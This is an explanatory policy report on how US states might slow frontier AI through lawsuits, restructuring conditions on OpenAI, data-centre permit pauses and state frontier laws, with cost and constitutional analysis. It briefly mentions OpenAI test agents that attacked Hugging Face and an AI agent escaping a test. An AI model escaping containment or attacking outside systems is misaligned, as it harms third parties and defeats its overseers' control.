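OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Federal judges have accepted that argument in comparable cases. In 2007 a judge dismissed California's nuisance suit against six carmakers over greenhouse gases because he thought the elected branches should decide how much carbon dioxide was too much.

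The political question doctrine applies to federal courts, and these cases are in state courts, but California has a similar limit. Its judges can decline an unfair competition case that would make them set complex economic policy. They also can't use the unfair competition law to forbid conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. The companies will surely cite SB 53 and argue that the legislature studied catastrophic risk from frontier models and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban.

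The plaintiffs have a decent reply. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), a dispute about mobile phone prices, California's Supreme Court distinguished between conduct that the legislature has permitted and conduct that it has failed to prohibit. SB 53 doesn't permit developers to train dangerous models, and it leaves the state's other legal powers intact. Judges also routinely decide whether a company took an unreasonable risk.

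The objection has more force against some orders than others. Deciding whether OpenAI should have isolated its test agents is ordinary work for a judge. But to decide whether five companies should stop building better models, a single trial judge in San Francisco would have to weigh jobs, competition with China and possible cures for diseases against a small or large chance of disaster, on behalf of the whole country.

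### Can a court reach development outside its state?

The San Francisco cases benefit from being in California, where courts have broad authority over Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four have their headquarters there. An injunction binds a company wherever it operates, so OpenAI could not escape one by moving a training run to a data centre in Texas.

Florida and the eight other states have less authority over OpenAI. The company is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so courts in these nine states have authority over it mainly because it sells ChatGPT to their residents. A claim that ChatGPT hurt a child in Tampa easily falls within that authority. An order about a model that OpenAI is still building in another state is much less connected to what happened in Florida, and it also raises a dormant commerce clause issue. Uthmeier can reply that OpenAI will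 offer the finished model to Floridians, and that hackers or runaway agents can do damage in Florida from anywhere. A cautious judge might compromise by restricting what OpenAI releases in Florida, which would not slow development.

Even a nationwide order against OpenAI might not slow the industry much. If OpenAI stopped for six months and its nearest rival was two months behind, the most capable model would arrive about two months late. The nonprofits avoid most of this problem by suing five companies, but developers in China and any American company they left out could keep training new models.

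A settlement seems more likely than a court-ordered ban, since states settle most of the large consumer cases they bring. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it good reason to resolve lawsuits first. It could agree to outside checks during training in exchange for ending several cases at once. If the parties ask, a judge can make such a deal an enforceable court order without anyone having to prove that training models is a nuisance.

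### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware already have an agreement with OpenAI that can delay a model. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, sought to restructure its for-profit business in 2025. The attorneys general of both states had a say because they protect charitable assets and OpenAI is a Delaware company that operates from California. In April 2025, ten former employees asked them to block the plan, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. That October, both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to proceed under conditions set out in Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding.

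Under those documents, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, including by halting its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

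The committee has express power to halt releases but not training runs, though it also oversees safety during development and could demand safeguards there. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, which gives him some independence. In November 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release.

The attorneys general don't control how the committee votes. California's agreement is binding, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes, so Bonta could go to court if OpenAI ignored a halt or took away the committee's power to order one. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could act under her authority over charities. If the committee approved a model that Bonta thought dangerous, he would have a much harder case, because he would have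 to show that its members had failed in their duties, not just that he disagreed with them.

Outsiders generally can't enforce the conditions themselves and have to persuade the officials to do it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because it thought the terms did too little to protect the nonprofit's mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). When Bonta sued in November, he relied on unfair competition and public nuisance claims. A veto over releases would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were being tested inside OpenAI.

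## Can states slow development through electricity and land?

Even a developer that wins every lawsuit needs electricity to train a model. The state and county where a data centre is built control much of what it needs, including land, a grid connection and permits for its generators. Officials who withhold one of these don't have to prove that AI is dangerous. New York and Texas delayed new data centres in 2026, and several incoming governors have promised to do the same in 2027.

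### Where the largest sites are

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so training is easiest when they sit close together, and developers therefore want a few enormous sites. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computing equipment at each site can draw, excluding cooling. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average.

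| Site | State | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX's AI business) | Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | Below 1,531 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Below 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Below 824 MW | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
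| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | Below 824 MW | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

The six sites are in six states, so no governor controls more than one of them. Developers can also rent from each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's AI business owns. And a company can spread a training run over several sites if it builds fast enough links between them, as Microsoft has done with its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

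### Which approvals do states control?

Counties and cities decide through zoning whether a data centre can be built on a particular plot. A utility or grid operator decides when it can connect to the grid, under terms set by state regulators, whom the governor appoints in many states. State environmental agencies issue permits for stormwater from construction sites and air pollution from on-site gas plants. Local authorities often supply the cooling water. States can also withdraw tax breaks, which makes a data centre more expensive but doesn't block construction.

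A project usually needs all of the permits, so a moratorium (a temporary halt) on any one of them can delay it. A permanent ban is legally riskier. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts will strike down most absolute local bans because they exclude a lawful use of land. Even so, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved such a ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

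### The Texas pauses

Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state. On August 3 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the main Texas grid. The grid's operator, ERCOT, immediately paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. Between 250 and 300 projects, most of them data centres, faced a several-month wait, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. ERCOT could still process their applications during the audit, the law firm Pillsbury notes.

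National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two gaps in the order. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's grid, and a site that generates all its own power may not need ERCOT's approval. A site with its own gas plant needs an air permit, so Abbott largely closed the second gap on September 21 when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

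The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost re-election. The grid pause seems to have continued, since National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and regulators will discuss them a week later.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, has promised a moratorium on new data-center permits from January 19 until the legislature passes protections. But she doubts she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A majority of state senators have signed on to a bill that would set water, cooling and grid rules from September 2027, so she and the legislature may reach a deal fairly quickly.

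### What other states have done

| State | Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Halt to new permits, by governor's order of July 14 | Data centres of 50 MW or more, unless the state had already deemed the application complete | Expected to last up to a year |
| Maine | Bill to halt permits until November 2027 | Data centres above 20 MW | Vetoed on April 24 |
| Pennsylvania | Governor's order of August 18 | Developers must get local approval before state permits and pay for their own energy infrastructure | Signed |
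| Arizona | Three-year halt to tax exemptions | New applicants | In effect; Democrats want a moratorium too |
| New Mexico | Promised governor's order, and a planned bill that might last 18 months | New large data centres | Expected in January 2027 |

New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no end date, so the moratorium could last longer than the year Governor Kathy Hochul's office expects.

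The 50-megawatt threshold is high enough to let some frontier training through. The 25,000 H100 chips that could complete a 10^26 run in four months would need about 35 megawatts, or roughly 45 with cooling. A company could therefore train a model covered by New York's RAISE Act in a new data centre that the moratorium doesn't cover. (The leading developers now want far more power than that, so they would notice the limit.)

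Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres because it would hurt a part of the state that needed jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). She broadly supported the idea of a moratorium, as Mak and Hewitt Jones report in *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill* (2026). She also signed a law that denies data centres some business incentives.

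Arizona gave developers time to apply for the tax break before its halt began. The state had approved 107 applications by then, according to Boan in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*.

### How much would the pauses delay?

According to Thomas's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (2026), the nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause on data centers hold 159 gigawatts (GW), or 41%, of the country's planned capacity. But in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 GW.

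The estimates are so far apart mainly because companies announce many data centres that they never build. In August, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests for more than 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Pausing projects that companies would not have built anyway causes no delay. Rystad Energy, a consultancy, expects companies to build 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced nationwide for 2027 to 2030. Only 16% of that 121 GW still needs approval.

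Longer pauses would matter more. If the pauses last another year, Rystad Energy expects installed capacity at the end of 2029 to be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. The difference equals three to four months of construction at the pace it forecasts for 2029 and 2030. These figures cover all types of data centre and depend heavily on how quickly agencies clear their backlogs. If approvals take six to eight months instead of two after a pause ends, even the shorter Texas pause would delay about 7 GW.

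Data centres are often late anyway. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Despite the opposition, capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

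Developers also have several ways around a pause:

- They can build elsewhere. About half of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects but that nobody has started building is in states with no statewide pause or change of regulator, such as Virginia and Indiana.
- They can generate their own power, if the state still issues air permits.
- They can apply early. Rystad Energy thinks some Texas developers will get stormwater permits before they need them, so that they can clear land before a new pause begins.

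In *Election Aftershocks*, Nieboer (2026) expects developers to line up more backup sites as local opposition grows. Developers already hold land for an estimated 272 GW of capacity. Opposition can still stop a project. In July, it led a company to abandon a 2,100-acre data centre planned near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia. But a large developer with other sites ready may lose little time.

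New charges may outlast the pauses. A data centre that signs a power contract in Virginia from January will have to commit for 14 years and may have to put up $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. The collateral for a 1,000-megawatt site could come to $1.5 billion. Such terms may end a speculative project with no customer, but they are less of an obstacle for a company already spending tens of billions on a site it expects to fill.

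### An 18-month delay in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, OpenAI's New Mexico site, is a 1,400-acre campus near the Mexican border that will supply computing for Oracle and OpenAI. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects on her first day, and that a moratorium might last 18 months. Suppose the moratorium delayed the whole site for that long.

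Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. The site's planned 1.75 GW is about a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity of roughly 7 GW (Quartz, 2026), or nearer 30% if the 7 GW includes cooling. OpenAI also rents computing capacity outside Stargate, so the site's share of OpenAI's total capacity is smaller.

If OpenAI would otherwise have had 7 GW on the day the site was due, and its capacity was doubling every year, it would have 5.25 GW without the site and need about five months to reach 7 GW. A year later, still without the site, it would be just over two months behind the 14 GW it would otherwise have had. An 18-month delay at one site would therefore set the company's total capacity back by much less than 18 months.

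Training might not fall behind at all, because developers use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. If OpenAI had planned to use 3.5 of its 7 GW for training, it could still do so with a total of 5.25 GW by giving customers slower service or tighter usage limits.

The cost of a pause would depend heavily on its timing. Nieboer estimates that leaving a site idle for a year after the hardware arrives costs between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt, which would be $15 billion to $26 billion here. Before construction starts, the cost is under $1 million per megawatt. To avoid the higher cost, OpenAI would try hard to install the chips somewhere else.

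The moratorium Haaland has promised will probably spare most of the site, because it would pause new projects and Epoch AI includes planned data centres in its ranking only after construction has started. State Representative Nathan Small, an early backer of Project Jupiter, now supports a moratorium. His colleague Micaela Lara Cadena suspects House leaders who backed the site of joining the campaign "to dilute" it.

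### Did any state act to slow AI?

None of these states said it was acting to slow AI development. Hochul cited utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers. Abbott wanted to protect the grid, water supplies and communities. In New Mexico, Small pointed to constituents' worries about electricity prices and water. Some campaigners do want to slow AI this way. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. But the state measures address data centres' local effects, such as their use of electricity and water, and Abbott's audit also covers cryptocurrency mines.

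A state's motive for a pause affects how long it lasts. Hochul will lift hers when New York finishes its environmental standards, and Hinojosa wants one until Texas has laws to protect residents. A developer that pays for its own power plant and recycles its cooling water could satisfy most of these demands without making its models safer. A state that wanted to wait for better AI safety would need a different condition for ending the pause, and probably a new statute, because permit officials can't usually refuse a water permit because of what an AI model might do.

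### Can Washington override the states?

The federal government can speed up its own approvals but mostly can't grant state approvals. Trump's July 2025 order on data centres told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for large projects. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A county's zoning rules generally can't block a project there, but state environmental rules may still apply. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require a permit for a private mine in a national forest, because a state can regulate pollution on federal land even if it can't decide what the land is for. State agencies also issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act.

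It is even harder for the federal government to intervene in the main Texas grid, because the grid lies almost entirely within the state and the federal regulator that oversees interstate power lines has little authority over it.

Congress could override state control of siting, as it did for interstate gas pipelines. Once pipeline builders have federal approval, they can take land, even land a state owns. In November the Senate approved a preliminary version of the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act. Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*, argue that it would limit the power of state attorneys general and tribal authorities to stop new power lines and pipelines, and would let developers ignore air and water rules. They are openly hostile to the bill. They expect heavy revisions and think it could fail in the new House.

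Trump criticised Hochul's moratorium as harmful to the economy. Yet in his December 2025 order, he asked advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI rules but leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. Overriding those laws would carry an obvious political risk. Nieboer reports that limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes in November, with median support of about 77% both in counties Trump won in 2024 and in those he lost.

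## How heavy a burden are differing state laws?

Most critics of state AI regulation worry about the work of complying with many different laws on the same product, a burden that is harder to see than the empty sites left by a data-centre moratorium. They call these laws a patchwork and want Congress to replace them with a single national rule. The White House wants this too, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

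### The case against a patchwork

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, gives the fullest account of how a patchwork of state laws would slow AI. In its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener argues that companies would spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. He adds that fifty sets of rules would split one big market into fifty small ones, reducing the reward for building anything new. And if a product might get its maker sued in one important state, insurers may refuse to cover it and the maker may withdraw it everywhere.

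Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer go further in an essay on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, arguing that even the richest developers can't afford to train a model to two different standards, let alone fifty. Small changes in training can also alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, so a rule written in New York could change the answers someone gets in Utah. They expect small companies without compliance lawyers to suffer most, and they want the United States to stay ahead of China. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), free-market groups led by Americans for Prosperity likewise told Congress that fragmented regulation threatens national security and asked for temporary preemption of certain state laws.

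Keith reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, also worries about small firms and adds that states may define the same AI product differently. The App Association, which represents small software companies, also warned of heavy costs, but conceded to S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

These critics make two complaints. One is that a company has to follow fifty sets of rules, and the other is that it has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, make the second complaint about businesses that operate nationwide. But a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere has only one set of rules to follow, so the remaining objection is to who wrote them. Frazier and Thierer seem to care most about that. They object to Albany and Sacramento dictating national standards, yet suggest that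 Congress could easily make those same standards federal.

### How many of these laws cover frontier developers?

Much of the evidence about small firms concerns businesses that use AI rather than the few that build frontier models. Crenshaw and Richards start from a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank, expected to eliminate 40,000 jobs in the state by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to estimate that similar rules nationwide would eliminate 92,000 jobs if they slowed small firms' investment in AI, and up to 713,000 if they lowered productivity by 1%, the drop the institute had projected for Colorado. Even if one of these estimates is right, it is very little evidence about the burden of SB 53, because that law places no duties on a small business that only uses AI, such as a café that writes its menus with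 a chatbot.

CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and warns that more such legislation could slow AI innovation "to a crawl". None of the 131 laws was written for frontier developers, because the count ends on July 10, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53 and five months before Hochul signed RAISE.

*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, sorts the 136 state AI laws the firm had counted by late November. Of those, 110 put no duties on private companies that build or deploy AI. Most of these deal with deepfakes (65 laws) or the government's own use of AI (19), and the rest do things like set up study groups. Of the other 26 laws, 15 cover companies using AI in narrow settings such as health insurance and food delivery. Only four put broad duties on developers, and of those only SB 53 targets frontier developers.

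The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives full-year figures. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect private development or use. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) gives one very broad count and one very narrow one. Winters and Weiland wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposes preemption, so they had as much reason to prefer a small number as CCIA had to prefer a large one.

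| Source | What it counts | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winters and Weiland, from a Vanderbilt database | Anything about AI, to August 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState | Anything about AI, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| CCIA | Anything about AI, to July 2025 | 1,134 | 131 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI | 210 | 20 |
| Winters and Weiland, from a privacy association's tracker | General rules for private organisations, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 |

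Frontier developers also have to obey laws that aren't written specifically for them, such as those on companion chatbots, but these cover products on sale and have little to do with training. A small number of laws could still be a heavy burden, because one licensing law in California would affect OpenAI more than many laws that only set up study groups.

### Would preemption save $600 billion?

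CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

Wagener bases his estimate of contract savings on the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. He takes a CCIA study's finding that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a 3% gain. He expects contractors to pass all of it on in lower prices. He offers no evidence for the 20%, and the multiplication works only if he means 20 percentage points. If 40% of contractors' staff already use AI, a 20% increase brings that to 48%, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

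The tax estimate has a much bigger problem. Wagener takes a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3% of the extra output each year, and he credits the whole amount to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade if state laws stayed in force. If state laws instead reduced AI's benefit by a tenth, preemption would bring in $56 billion, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, under $6 billion. Wagener does not estimate the cost of any actual state law.

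Penn Wharton's researchers think it is too early to project AI's effect on the budget, but they tentatively estimate that it will lower deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. That estimate covers AI as a whole, while CCIA claims 50% more from preemption alone. The 17.3% figure is also doubtful. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that a Yale team found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI raises growth only slowly, whereas Wagener expects $47 billion to come in that year.

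Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion. His later estimate is more than double that, mainly because he switched to a different forecast of AI's effect on GDP. A realistic range would probably run from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars, and most of the saving would come from pre-empting laws about using AI.

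### What does compliance cost?

Hours of work are a better guide to the burden on a developer, though the estimates are rough:

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Method | First-year burden per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers, 2024 | Commerce Department | Agency's own estimate, 5,000 hours a year shared among up to 15 companies | About 333 hours |
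| New York's RAISE bill, in a version that still required audits | Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute | Asked several language models to read the bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours |
| California privacy rules on risk assessments | Outside economists, commissioned by the state | Interviews with industry | 120 hours, or $6,768 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | The same economists | Their own judgment, informed by those interviews | 240 to 360 hours, or up to $32,810 |

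*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the two California estimates and the federal one. Trade groups including CCIA told the Commerce Department that its figure was much too low. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the RAISE estimate, which is weak because it comes from a language model rather than people with compliance experience, and such models' estimates vary widely. But Rinehart opposed the bill and works for a free-market think tank, so he had no reason to choose a low number. No government seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 costs developers.

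Even his highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is small for a frontier developer. If lawyers charging $500 an hour did all the work, it would cost $1.4 million, about a day's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. He expects 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Illinois's audits will add to the cost, as will the fees that New York and Illinois charge developers to fund their regulators.

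The California privacy rules cost much more in total because they may apply to as many as 52,000 businesses. The economists expected those businesses to spend $207 million on risk assessments and $835 million on automated decisions in the first year. A trade group can fairly call that a heavy burden on the economy, but those costs aren't evidence against a law that covers a handful of very rich developers.

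### Can a developer obey all three frontier laws at once?

Two laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. If they merely differ, a company can meet the stricter version of each duty and satisfy both. For California, New York and Illinois, that would look like this:

| Duty | Strictest version | How to satisfy every state |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | New York and Illinois: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Send every state its report by the earlier deadline |
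| Transparency reports | Illinois: risk summaries in machine-readable form | Publish one report in that form |
| Disclosure statement | Illinois: renewal every year | Renew in New York at the same time |
| Whistleblowing | California and Illinois: an anonymous channel inside the company | Open one channel to staff everywhere |
| Independent audit | Illinois: every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor |

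A developer can comply with all of these duties at once. Wilson Sonsini is the source for the machine-readable format. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that existing compliance programmes should need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois law. This compatibility is partly deliberate. New York copied much of SB 53, and Illinois usually took the more robust version where the two differed, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* conclude that the three laws form a national standard in practice.

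The developer still has to report to three agencies, which could interpret the same words differently. One might decide that an AI agent's escape from a test was a critical safety incident while another decides it wasn't. The sensible response is to report it to all three, which adds paperwork but creates no conflict between the laws.

Schruers gave an example of a conflict between laws that require websites to check users' ages and laws that restrict the personal data needed to do it. This may be a real problem for a company with a chatbot for teenagers, but it has nothing to do with the frontier laws.

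Nor do the frontier laws force anyone to train two models, as Frazier and Thierer fear, because none of them prescribes how to train a model or what it must answer. If two states did demand different answers, a developer could often comply without retraining. Rinehart points out that leading companies are building filters and monitoring systems that sit on top of the model, and a filter can vary from state to state. (A law about training data would be harder to deal with this way.)

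### Will the next laws differ more?

The strongest counterargument is that the three laws match because they are the first three, and later ones may not. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that dramatically different state approaches to frontier AI could create the patchwork that critics describe. New York's requirements could also diverge from California's without another law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that SB 53 doesn't give to any California agency.

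Pending bills differ in how closely they follow SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that Massachusetts's bill follows it closely. Michigan's would define covered companies by their spending on computing instead of their revenue, and would let them decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS also finds that the most demanding bills have failed, that legislators in different states coordinate, and that the same few companies lobby all of them. These are decent reasons to expect more copying between states.

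The burden depends on how closely states copy each other's laws. If all fifty states passed frontier laws, and the first took Rinehart's top figure of 2,810 hours while each later one added a tenth of that work, a developer would need about 16,600 hours, or eight full-time staff. If every state wrote its law from scratch and none of the work carried over, the developer would need 140,500 hours, or about 70 staff. At $500 an hour, that would cost about $70 million, or 14% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a smaller competitor might not be able to.

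State laws could also conflict outright. One state might require developers to give an outside tester a copy of an unreleased model, while another, to prevent theft, might forbid copies from leaving the company. A developer could not comply with both by following the stricter rule. But this possibility is a better argument for a federal rule on sharing unreleased models than for removing SB 53, which does not conflict with any other law.

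### Would state laws let China catch up?

According to CSIS, the administration wants to remove state rules mainly to win the AI race, particularly against China. That argument works only if state rules delay American developers substantially compared with the size of their lead.

Neither CCIA nor Frazier and Thierer gives a figure for the delay. If the American lead is six months, a week lost to a late transparency report would use up about 4% of it, and a 60-day hold on training, which no state imposes, would use up a third. The capability scores for 2026 show no obvious slowdown under SB 53, although a week's delay would be too small to see in them. Most of the compliance work can also be done while a model trains, so even 2,810 hours of it need not add a day to development.

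American developers also accept stricter rules elsewhere. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and cover more kinds of risk. When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the EU's code of practice, RAISE's sponsors claimed this showed the "absurdity" of the arguments against their bill (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). That overstates the point a little, because EU law binds these companies anyway and signing the code is the easy way to comply. Still, a developer that already does the European paperwork has less left to do to comply with New York's law.

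The federal government has put security ahead of speed when its concerns were serious enough. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic frontier models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. No state frontier law has directly restricted access to a frontier model.

The laws might even help the United States keep its lead, because all three require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. A Chinese company that stole a finished model would immediately gain months, far more than it could gain from the time an American rival spends on paperwork. It is uncertain how much the laws improve security, because a company can comply by accurately describing weak protections.

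### Negligible or crippling?

Critics of the frontier laws tend to call them both useless and ruinous in the same article. Rinehart warns of "regulatory theater" and a heavy set of requirements, then estimates that compliance would take roughly one full-time employee. One extra salary won't make the US lose the AI race to China. Critics can avoid the contradiction by saying which law they mean, since Colorado's might be costly for small firms while SB 53 is cheap for OpenAI. They can also avoid it by admitting that they fear the laws that might come next.

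Supporters have the opposite problem. Alex Bores promised that RAISE "will not require many changes" to what most AI companies already do, which is a good argument for passing it but also a reason to doubt that it will slow anyone down.

A state that wants to delay a model's release can't promise that the delay will cost developers little. For a model that earns $10 million a day, a 60-day nationwide hold would postpone $600 million in sales, over 400 times the $1.4 million that Rinehart's highest estimate implies for paperwork. Supporters would have to argue that the extra safety is worth that much, and the industry's complaints about cost would be largely true.

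## Can one state regulate a model built in another?

A developer facing a hold that expensive would almost certainly sue, and one of its first arguments would be that New York has no right to regulate a model trained in Texas. The argument relies on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long read this as also limiting the states, even where Congress has not legislated.

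Courts apply three tests, and a state law has to pass all of them:

1. It must not discriminate against businesses from other states.
2. It must not control conduct that takes place wholly outside the state.
3. Its burden on interstate commerce must not be clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. Lawyers call this Pike balancing, after the case that established it.

The ban on discriminating against out-of-state businesses matters least here. The Court struck down a New Jersey law that closed the state's landfills to other states' rubbish, but the frontier laws treat a developer in San Francisco the same as one in Albany. Even Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who make Andreessen Horowitz's case against many state AI laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, concede that few AI proposals openly discriminate. A law can also fall mostly on companies based elsewhere, as Illinois's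 does, without being discriminatory. In 1978 the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, although Maryland had no oil producers of its own.

### Cantaloupes, beer and the early internet

In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state before shipping them. The grower already had a packing shed 31 miles away in California, and a new one in Arizona would have cost about $200,000. Arizona wanted buyers to know that such good melons came from Arizona. The Court accepted that aim as legitimate but thought it far too slight to justify making a company build a shed it didn't need. It said a law that treats everyone alike should stand unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". That wording favours the state, because the burden must be clearly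 excessive while the benefits need only be putative, or supposed.

In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer companies promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. A brewer planning a discount in Massachusetts had to consider what it had promised Connecticut. The Court said that a state can't regulate commerce that happens wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affects people inside, and that judges should consider what would happen if many or all states passed similar laws. Farlow, in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, thinks both ideas could threaten state AI laws.

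In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge blocked a New York law on sexual material online. Websites at the time couldn't tell where their visitors were, so a publisher in Oregon had to follow New York's rule for all its visitors. According to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, the ruling depended on that technical limit and did not exempt all online activity from state regulation. Because the ruling came from a trial court, no other court has to follow it.

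### The pork case

In 2018 California voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, even if the farm is elsewhere. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers in other states. Two farm groups sued. They estimated that compliance would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2%.

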